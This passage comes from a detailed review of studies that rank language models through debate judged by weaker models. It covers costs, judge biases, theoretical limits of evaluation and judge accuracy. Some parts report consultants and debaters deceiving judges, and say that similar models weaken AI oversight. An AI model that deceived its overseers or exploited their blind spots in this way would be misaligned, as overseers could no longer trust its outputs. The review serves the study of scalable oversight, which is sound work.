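| Moniri and colleagues | GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena | 33 of 36 pairs, 9 models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five leading models | Chatbot Arena | Spearman 0.92, 9 and 15 models |
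| FlagEval-Debate | Experts and audience | None published | – |
| Pecher | None, scored on answers | None | – |

### What agreement with a leaderboard can prove

High agreement with an established ranking shows that the verdicts aren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that debate is better than the method behind that ranking, since a perfect match would make the debates redundant. The case for debate depends on where the rankings differ, and the established ranking can't be used to decide which is right in those cases. Cao and Zhao treat the general agreement with accuracy as support for their method and the differences as "valuable nuance". Both could be true, but their paper has no independent evidence that Haiku reasons better than GPT-4o.

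The choice of benchmark to compare a tournament's rankings with also matters. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. GPQA's correlation with it was only 0.37 in Zhao and colleagues' nine-model comparison and 0.63 with 15 models, but that doesn't make GPQA a poor test of science. A tournament on chemistry questions that matched Chatbot Arena almost perfectly might be measuring how pleasant the models' answers are to read.

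Debates seem to reward presentation. When Moniri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, it most often named clarity or coherence. People may respond similarly. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each one. The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally scored it above the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

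An independent check is to compare models from the same developer, where the larger or newer one should usually be better. Moniri and colleagues found the expected order within the Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT families. Cao and Zhao's main tournament contains ten such pairs: three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and six from Mistral. The debates put nine in the expected order and narrowly missed the tenth, the two Mixtral models. Ranking by accuracy on the same 50 questions got all ten right. On this check, debate had no advantage over the accuracy test, which takes less compute, though one narrow miss doesn't show that debate is worse.

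None of these tournaments tested whether the debate ranking predicts which models do better on harder questions not used in the tournament, which would be a more demanding check. If the debate ranking predicted those results better than accuracy on the original questions did, its disagreements with accuracy would be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* ran this kind of test using paired comparisons of solutions instead of debates.

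### Costs and transcripts

Debate takes far more computation than an ordinary test. Cao and Zhao's main tournament needed about 22,000 speeches and at least 5,500 verdicts, while an ordinary test of the same 11 models takes 550 answers. Adding a model by having it debate all 11 others would require at least 5,500 speeches and verdicts combined, compared with 50 answers. Their binary search reduces that total to about 2,000. The debaters and the judge also have to read the earlier speeches, so the full difference in computation is larger.

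Cao and Zhao think debate is worth its cost because computation keeps getting cheaper while hard new questions, such as those in FrontierMath, which needed more than 60 mathematicians, get more expensive to write. The argument is reasonable if the alternative is a new test every year. But once a test has been written, it is cheap to run on each additional model, while debate remains expensive.

The total cost can still be low. Zhao and colleagues spent about $45 to rank nine models, or $5 per model, and put the cost of MT-Bench at $10 per model. They saved money by using Swiss pairing and some cheap models. If every participant cost as much as GPT-4o did at the time, each question would cost about 22 cents, or $8.80 for the 40 questions that a pair debates. The five judges receive 78% of the input text, so using a single judge would be much cheaper. But that would remove the discussion among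 judges, which seemed to help about as much as the debates did in Auto-Arena. Without the discussion, the correlation with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.917 to 0.883, though this is again a small difference for nine models.

Cao and Zhao promised to publish the 50 questions and the full record of their main tournament. *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset*, the page they created for this, still had no files on 6 July 2026, with a note that they would be there soon. Its description gives the total as more than 11,000 debate transcripts, but the tournament had 5,500 debates, with roughly 11,000 rounds between them.

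If the missing transcripts were published, other researchers could calculate proper error bars, check whether longer speeches won more often, and count how many of Con's alternatives were correct. They could also give the same debates to newer judges without paying for new speeches. But future models could train on the transcripts and learn the best arguments for both sides of all 50 questions, which would help them in a debate much more than knowing the answers.

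## Whether weaker judges rank stronger debaters

Cao and Zhao base their claim about weak judges on an experiment separate from their main tournament. Four models debated the 50 MMLU-Pro questions in seven tournaments, each with a different judge. Each tournament was a double round-robin of 600 debates, with each model taking part in 300. One judge was the copy of Llama 3.1 8B that Cao and Zhao had trained on the answers. The table shows how many debates each model won.

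| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 |
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the answers | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 |

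Six of the seven judges put the debaters in the same order. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose unreadable replies counted as wins for Pro.

Cao and Zhao conclude that the ranking is robust even with weak or contaminated judges, as long as the judges have "sufficient instruction-following capabilities".

The agreement is far beyond chance, since six judges from three developers all produced this order and a judge picking winners at random would do so one time in 24. Self-preference doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8×7B both ranked other models above themselves. The order also matches the models' accuracy on the same questions and their places in the main tournament.

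### Which judges were weaker than the debaters

Most of these verdicts don't test the claim, because at least one of the debaters was no more accurate than the judge. The table below compares the accuracy of the judges and debaters on the same 50 questions. The last column shows how many more debates Mistral Large won than GPT-4o mini.

| Judge | Accuracy | Debaters more accurate than the judge | Mistral Large's lead over GPT-4o mini |
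|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | None | 24 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | None | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | Mistral Large | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini | 5 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8×7B | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 82% (50% before training) | None | 2 |

Only two of the 36 combinations of a working judge and a pair of debaters are full tests, in which the judge is less accurate than both debaters. The judges in these tests were Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×7B, and the debaters in both were Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini. The trained Llama might provide a third test, since it had only memorised the answers that raised its accuracy to 82%. Mistral 7B could have provided three more, but its verdicts were unusable.

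In both full tests, the judge barely separated the debaters. If the debates were independent, chance would typically move the difference between two models' totals by about 14 wins. Llama's difference of 5 and Mixtral's of 12 are both smaller. The three more accurate judges produced larger differences, of 24 to 41 wins, although GPT-4o's 24 falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8×7B and the trained Llama all put Mistral Large ahead, which is some evidence of a real difference, but three judges choosing at random would all favour Mistral Large one time in eight. Adding up the differences doesn't strengthen the evidence much, because Llama and Mixtral together gave Mistral Large 17 more wins, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 20. The tournaments also shared the same 50 questions, so if those questions happened to suit Mistral Large,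 every judge's results would tend to favour it.

These totals are an indirect measure, because only 100 of each model's 300 debates were against the other. Even if the whole difference came from those 100, Mistral Large would have won them by about 53 to 47 with Llama as judge and 56 to 44 with Mixtral as judge. Two equally good debaters could produce either score by chance in 100 debates.

The results don't show that weak judges fail, either. Under Mixtral, a true lead of 33 wins, the same as under Mistral Large, would be well within the range of chance. There is too little data on the one pair that matters. Cao and Zhao's evidence supports the narrower claim that a judge of modest accuracy can tell a strong debater from a weak one. Mixtral, which answered 19 of the 50 questions correctly, gave GPT-4o mini 63 more wins than it gave a copy of itself.

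### The same order with smaller gaps

Llama 3.1 8B ranked the debaters in the same order as GPT-4o, but with much smaller gaps between them. The next table shows how far each debater's total wins were above or below 150, the number expected if every debate were a coin toss. The middle column shows GPT-4o's figures scaled down to 27%.

| Debater | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, shrunk to 27% | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
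| Mistral Large | +65 | +18 | +17 |
| GPT-4o mini | +41 | +11 | +12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | −24 | −7 | −6 |
| Mistral 7B | −82 | −22 | −23 |

The match is partly luck, since chance typically moves each of Llama's totals by eight or nine wins. But it shows how a judge can keep the order and still lose most of its ability to tell debaters apart. Suppose a judge copies a good judge's verdict in a share k of debates and tosses a coin in the rest. If the good judge separates two debaters by s percentage points, this judge separates them by k × s. The order stays the same for any k above zero, but the gaps become harder to detect as k falls.

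The gaps are so small that, if Llama's totals were exactly its long-run averages, a repeat of its tournament would produce the same order only about half the time.

There are several possible reasons for the shrinkage. Llama may have misunderstood many of the arguments and guessed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that some judges that failed to benefit from a debate summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, and Llama may have done the same. It may also have favoured one side because of its prior beliefs. Or many of its replies may have been unreadable and counted for Pro, as Mistral 7B's were. Unreadable replies alone would explain the shrinkage if they made up about 73% of Llama's replies and it otherwise judged as well as GPT-4o. Cao and Zhao don't report how many were unreadable, so these explanations are hard to separate.

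Accuracy on the questions didn't determine how well a judge separated the debaters. Mixtral was less accurate than Llama but kept about 85% of GPT-4o's gaps between debaters, slightly more than Mistral Large did. The trained Llama had the highest accuracy but kept only about 36%, little more than the untrained version. So memorising the answers doesn't seem to have made Llama a much better judge of arguments, and a model with a low test score isn't necessarily a bad judge.

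### The same transcripts under three judges

Khan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because their three judges read the same debate transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo judged the 40 matches of their Swiss tournament first, followed by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Only the debaters could see the stories.

They report that stronger judges spread the debaters' ratings over a wider range. The individual match results show by how much:

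| Judge | Average separation | Matches with a different winner than under GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4 points | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 7.5 points | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.1 points | 6 of 40 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's ranking of the 20 debaters was still very similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. All three judges had the same three debaters at the top and the same four at the bottom. The rankings differed mostly in the middle, where the debaters were closer. But three of GPT-3.5-Turbo's six disagreements with GPT-4-Turbo were not over near-ties, since GPT-4-Turbo had given its winner between 57% and 59% of the debates.

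GPT-4-Turbo had helped to select or revise many of the speeches, so it may have separated the debaters widely because the speeches suited its preferences. Five matches suggest that this is not the only explanation. In these, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 both favoured a debater that submitted its first draft over an opponent that had GPT-4-Turbo's help. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences should have narrowed its margin here, but it still separated the debaters by 9.1 points on average, compared with 4.5 for Claude 2.1 and 1.3 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo's margin may be small partly because it favoured its own speeches, since it was the losing debater in four of the five matches.

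These results are better evidence for Cao and Zhao's claim than their own experiment is, because both debaters had an advantage over the judge in every match. But that advantage was access to the story. A judge can follow an argument about a story they haven't read and check whether a quotation is genuine, but may be unable to follow a derivation in quantum mechanics without understanding the subject.

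Kenton and colleagues tested questions with and without a source text. They took opening speeches by five debaters, paired them in 512 debates without rebuttals, and calculated ratings with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. Stronger models tended to have higher ratings, but the ratings were closer together on tasks without a source text. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge relied less on the speeches when it could use its own knowledge. Cao and Zhao's MMLU-Pro questions have no source text either, so the wide separation in debates about stories may not carry over to them.

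Kenton and colleagues also calculated ratings with a weaker judge, Gemini Pro 1.0. The results were broadly similar, but Gemma 7B, a small debater, did relatively better. The weaker judge may have missed flaws in Gemma's arguments, which would narrow the gaps between debaters. It may also have favoured Gemma because Google developed both models, but this wouldn't by itself explain the difference, since Google also developed the stronger judge, Gemini Pro 1.5.

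### How many debates a weak judge needs

If a weak judge only shrinks the gaps, more debates can make up for it. Let w be a debater's long-run win rate against its opponent and s its distance from 50%, both written as fractions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent debates needed is about

n = 7.84 × w(1 − w) / s²

When the two models are close, the formula gives roughly 2/s² debates, so halving the separation s quadruples the number needed. The next table applies the formula to a strong judge and two weaker ones. One weaker judge keeps 54% of the strong judge's separation, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did compared with GPT-4-Turbo, and the other keeps 27%, as Llama 3.1 8B did compared with GPT-4o.

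| Win rate under the strong judge | Debates needed, strong judge | Judge keeping 54% | Judge keeping 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 160 | 670 |
| 60% | 190 | 670 | 2,700 |
| 55% | 780 | 2,700 | 10,800 |

The number of available questions soon limits the number of debates. Each question provides two debates per pair of debaters, so 10,800 debates would take 5,400 questions. MMLU-Pro has enough, but GPQA's main set has only 448, and repeating debates on those would be a poor substitute for new questions.

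The totals of all debates by Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini give another estimate of the number of questions needed. If the lead observed under each judge were the true one, a tournament like Cao and Zhao's, which used 50 questions, would need about 130 with GPT-4o as judge, 530 with Mixtral 8×7B and 3,100 with Llama 3.1 8B. These estimates are very rough because the leads are so uncertain, but they suggest that the experiment was too small for its weakest judges.

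The same formula gives the smallest difference that the few hundred matches in Hugging Face's account of FlagEval-Debate can reliably detect. With 300 matches between two models, that is a win rate of about 58%. If a weak judge kept only 27% of a strong judge's separation, the better model would have to win about 80% of its debates under the strong judge to reach 58% under the weak one. A few hundred matches may therefore be enough to rank models that are far apart, but they won't separate close competitors under a weak judge.

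### Biases that more debates can't remove

More debates reduce random error, but they can't correct a judge's consistent preference for one debater's style. Suppose A would win 60% of its debates against B under an unbiased strong judge. A weak judge that preserves 27% of A's 10-point margin above 50% would give A 52.7%. If both judges also like B's longer speeches, and this lowers A's win rate by four percentage points, the strong judge still ranks A first with 56%, but the weak judge gives A 48.7% and ranks B first. After 10,000 debates, the weak judge's incorrect ranking would be statistically significant.

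The same bias therefore does more damage when the judge is weak, and a panel of weak judges won't help if they all share it. A shared bias can also make agreement between judges look more reassuring than it is. Cao and Zhao's six judges could have agreed partly because they all liked the same style, but style is unlikely to be the only reason, given the match with the debaters' accuracy.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that when judges mark answers as right or wrong, comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors may work better for one model than for the other. If a judge overrates every model by five points, their order doesn't change, but it may change if the judge overrates some models more than others.

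In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap beyond what chance would produce. They found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This could be a serious problem for ranking debaters with weak judges, because the weaker debater may also be more like the judge.

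Similarity between the judge and a debater could affect the verdict even if the judge doesn't favor familiar writing. Con chooses its own alternative answer, and a Con that makes the same mistakes as the judge is more likely to choose one the judge would also give. The judge could then reward Con for sharing its error. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in debates, but tournament transcripts would be enough to look for it.

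Choosing judges from different developers may also provide less protection over time. Goel and colleagues studied more than 100 open-weight models and found that the more capable models are, the more their mistakes resemble those of similarly capable models from other developers. If this continues, a panel of new models may provide fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. The panels Feng and colleagues tested on written answers were already only slightly more consistent than their best member.

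Some judge biases can be corrected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied how to find the best few items with a limited number of comparisons. One of its judges, GPT-4o mini, strongly favoured whichever answer was shown second. With a Llama judge and a budget of 120 comparisons, the basic method found half of the top items. Correcting for the judge's bias raised this to 61%, and also choosing comparisons that would help identify the top items raised it to 82%. Correcting a cheap judge was more cost-effective than paying for a leading model.

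This is encouraging for weak judges, but position is an easy bias to identify because one can swap the order without changing the answers. A debater's style is harder to separate from its ability. If the strongest debater also writes the longest speeches, one can't tell from the verdicts alone how much of its lead comes from length.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues take a different approach, called Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment. They found that judges comparing models' answers have large and differing biases, and trained a small neural network to adjust the Elo updates so that the judges disagree less. This may be useful when the judges' biases differ. It helps less with a bias they share, because a shared bias creates no disagreement to reduce.

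### Theoretical limits

A judge weaker than the models it scores can even reverse their order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) for questions with two possible answers, when the judge scores models by whether they agree with its own answers. Suppose the judge is right on 60 of 100 questions. Model A is right on those 60 and 10 others, and model B on those 60 and 30 others, so A's accuracy is 70% and B's is 90%. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they have given the same answer, so A agrees with the judge on 90 questions and B on 70, and the judge ranks A higher.

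The judge agrees with A on the 60 questions they both get right. It also agrees with A on the 30 they both get wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer, so it gives A a score of 90%. It agrees with B on the same 60 and on the 10 they both get wrong, so it gives B 70%. Every question that B gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against B.

The proof assumes that the better models are right whenever the judge is, which is rarely exactly true. The problem also appears with real models, but less severely. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to score ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed considerably, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

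Debate avoids this problem because the judge doesn't score the models' own answers. Each model defends the reference answer once and attacks it once, so a judge's mistaken belief about that answer affects both models in the same way. Being right more often than the judge therefore isn't automatically a disadvantage, but the ranking can still be wrong if the judge prefers one model's alternative answer or style.

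If a judge marks answers correctly at the same rate r for every model, its marks are guaranteed to put two models in the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 90% of marks correct, that is 20 percentage points. To guarantee the order of two models two points apart, more than 99% of marks would have to be correct. This is the worst case, in which the judge's errors all favor the weaker model and count against the stronger one, and most judges will do better. Still, high average agreement with the truth isn't enough to trust a close ranking.

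The same limit applies to debate verdicts if the true winner of each debate counts as the correct answer. Moniri and colleagues' student volunteers agreed with GPT-4 on 81.3% of verdicts. Even if the students were always right, this rate would guarantee the correct order only for models whose win rates differed by more than 37 points.

One remedy is to have experts mark a small sample and use it to correct the judge. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 answers by one model and experts also mark 100 of them. The average difference between the judge's marks and the experts' marks on those 100 estimates the judge's error, which one can subtract from the judge's score on the rest. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and Dorner and colleagues use a version that gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less informative.

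They prove that no unbiased method can use a random sample of expert marks more efficiently than this in their setting. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', and is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most ½ and the gain is at most a factor of two. Combining 100 expert marks with any number of the judge's marks then gives an estimate no more precise than 200 expert marks would. In tests with yes-or-no marks on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge express uncertainty helped, but the gain remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

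Such a correction would be even harder to apply to debate, because the reference answer only shows which side was correct, and experts would have to decide which debater had argued better. If the debaters know more than any available expert, nobody can mark the debates reliably. The theorem also covers human judges, so replacing a weak model with people who are less accurate than the evaluated model wouldn't remove the limit.

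Dorner and colleagues note that their limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than doing the task. Debate is meant to create this situation by having each debater point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. One way to test whether it succeeds is to compare how often weak judges pick the right answer with and without a debate.

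## Whether weaker judges pick the right answer

Cao and Zhao cite 2024 research as evidence that weaker models can reliably evaluate stronger ones through debate. But the main debate experiments that year mostly measured judge accuracy, not ranking. Khan and colleagues, for instance, calculate accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model. Neither copy is stronger, so even accurate verdicts can't be used to rank the debaters. Most later studies also had one model argue both sides.

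These results still matter for ranking, because a judge who can't follow the arguments has little chance of rewarding the better ones.

Researchers compare debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer. In most studies the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is correct only half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat, and debate can beat it even if judges do no better than they would alone.

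### Debates about stories

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. The workers alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with extracts that hired writers had chosen, and the story with the extracts and a written argument for each of two answers. They were most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

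The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, which might have been the problem. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Their 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes per judgment. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant.

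Judges in both experiments could open the story but lacked time. Later researchers hid the story and let the judge see only the debaters' speeches and short, verified quotations. Debate then looked much better. The first two rows of this table come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and the other two from Khan and colleagues.

| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
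|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 50% figures are estimates based on the judges' opening guesses, which nearly always gave the two answers similar odds.

With human debaters, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04), based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which was less often than judges wrongly rejected its correct answers. Consultancy with GPT-4 therefore looked safer than it would be with a model that was better at deceiving judges.

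The judges in the same experiment also stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their score was log₂ p minus 0.05 for each extra round, where p was the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three combinations of debaters and format. Judges in those three picked the right answer at least 74% of the time, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping immediately. This was partly because of the penalty for extra rounds, and otherwise because judges were sometimes confident in the wrong answer.

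The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study gave more reliable confidence ratings. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

The judge in the last row of the table hadn't read the story but was otherwise as capable as the debaters. When Khan and colleagues let a model judge read it, accuracy was 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knows nothing about the story and one that has the full text.

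Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debates depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with the same models. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets, had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate itself, and used four judges. Some questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these questions, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone. But all four judges were more accurate when they read the article themselves than when they judged a debate.

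On text questions with nothing hidden, including questions from MMLU and GPQA, debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over answering alone:

- Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate (p = 0.037), though with four judges tested, one such result could easily be luck.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.10).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate with debate.

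Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 could not benefit either, because the debaters had no knowledge that it lacked. They consider the results for the two judges of intermediate strength the best guide to how debate would work for supervising stronger models.

Debate looks more useful when a model chooses its own side. A consultant that argued alone for the answer it believed convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, weak judges caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. This tradeoff could be worthwhile for someone training a model, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

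### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. The proposer and the critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for something it would rate as false.

The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of solutions labelled correct that really are correct with the share of correct solutions that received that label. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 61% of the solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

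The table covers the code and logic pairings from the May 2026 paper and the three mathematics pairings that *When does debate help a weak judge?* added in June. Gains are in percentage points. The "bare solution" column, which I calculated from the published scores, compares debate with showing the judge the solution without speeches.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Macro-F1 gain over bare solution | Accuracy gain over consultancy |
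|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.1 | 17.2 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
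| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | −5.0 | 1.5 |

In the May paper, debate significantly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. The Qwen gain on code depended partly on the prompt, falling to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In mathematics, the benefit of debate depended on the baseline. With gpt-oss as the judge, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but gpt-oss did just as well when it saw only the solution, without any speeches. The researchers found that a consultant's long defence of its solution often persuaded the judge to agree, so part of debate's lead came from the harm consultancy did to the judge's accuracy. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse with debate than with no speeches.

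Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two code pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge with the solution alone. These judges also checked less often once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate worked through the solution themselves in at least 91% of debates.

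Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

Even the successful judges may have added little to the critic's opinion. Their macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. In one set of results from the June update, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because critics get harder questions wrong, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which fits that explanation.

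A commenter on the June post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really debating, and called the format "a scaffolded grader". The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. The researchers replied that, for the Qwen pairing on code, this would create a gap of only about one point between judges who guessed at random, whereas they observed a gap of 14 points. They also published the accuracy gains in the last column of the table, which are smaller but still significant in the same five pairings. These replies answer the statistical objection but not the one about the format.

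### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued both sides and cited sources the researchers supplied.

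Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics equally, by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), but this difference came from consultancy, which made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it after hearing a consultant argue against it.

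In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each claim, and the judges answered before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
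| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain for people may overstate the effect, because that group happened to start unusually low. Two other groups read the same kind of debate, and before they discussed it, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Based on the published percentages, accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 59%.

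Comparing people with models is also difficult because the people's accuracy was close to chance before the debate, while most of the models were already right at least 84% of the time and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues chose the model judges because they ranked below Opus 4.5 on general leaderboards, but those rankings don't establish that Opus knew more about these claims.

To study models with mistaken opinions, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate then improved accuracy significantly for GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three leading models. An instructed belief may be a poor substitute for a real one, because a model that keeps its false belief after reading the debate may just be following the instruction.

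Human judges were more accurate than model judges in every format in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human judges (69.8% against their 70.1%), and it reached 78.5% when it took on the background and opinions of a human participant. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so this doesn't show that a weaker model could do the same.

### Panels of judges

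Carro and colleagues found that voting worked well for human judges. When they combined individual verdicts into group votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the group that talked after reading the debate.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of language model judges, and discussion could lower it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was not required, the only judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

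For panels of model judges, variety seems to matter more than the number of judges. Seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

### Cooperation instead of debate

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether two experts should cooperate instead of debating. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could change its mind. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini or Gemma 3 4B, then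 chose the final answer.

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

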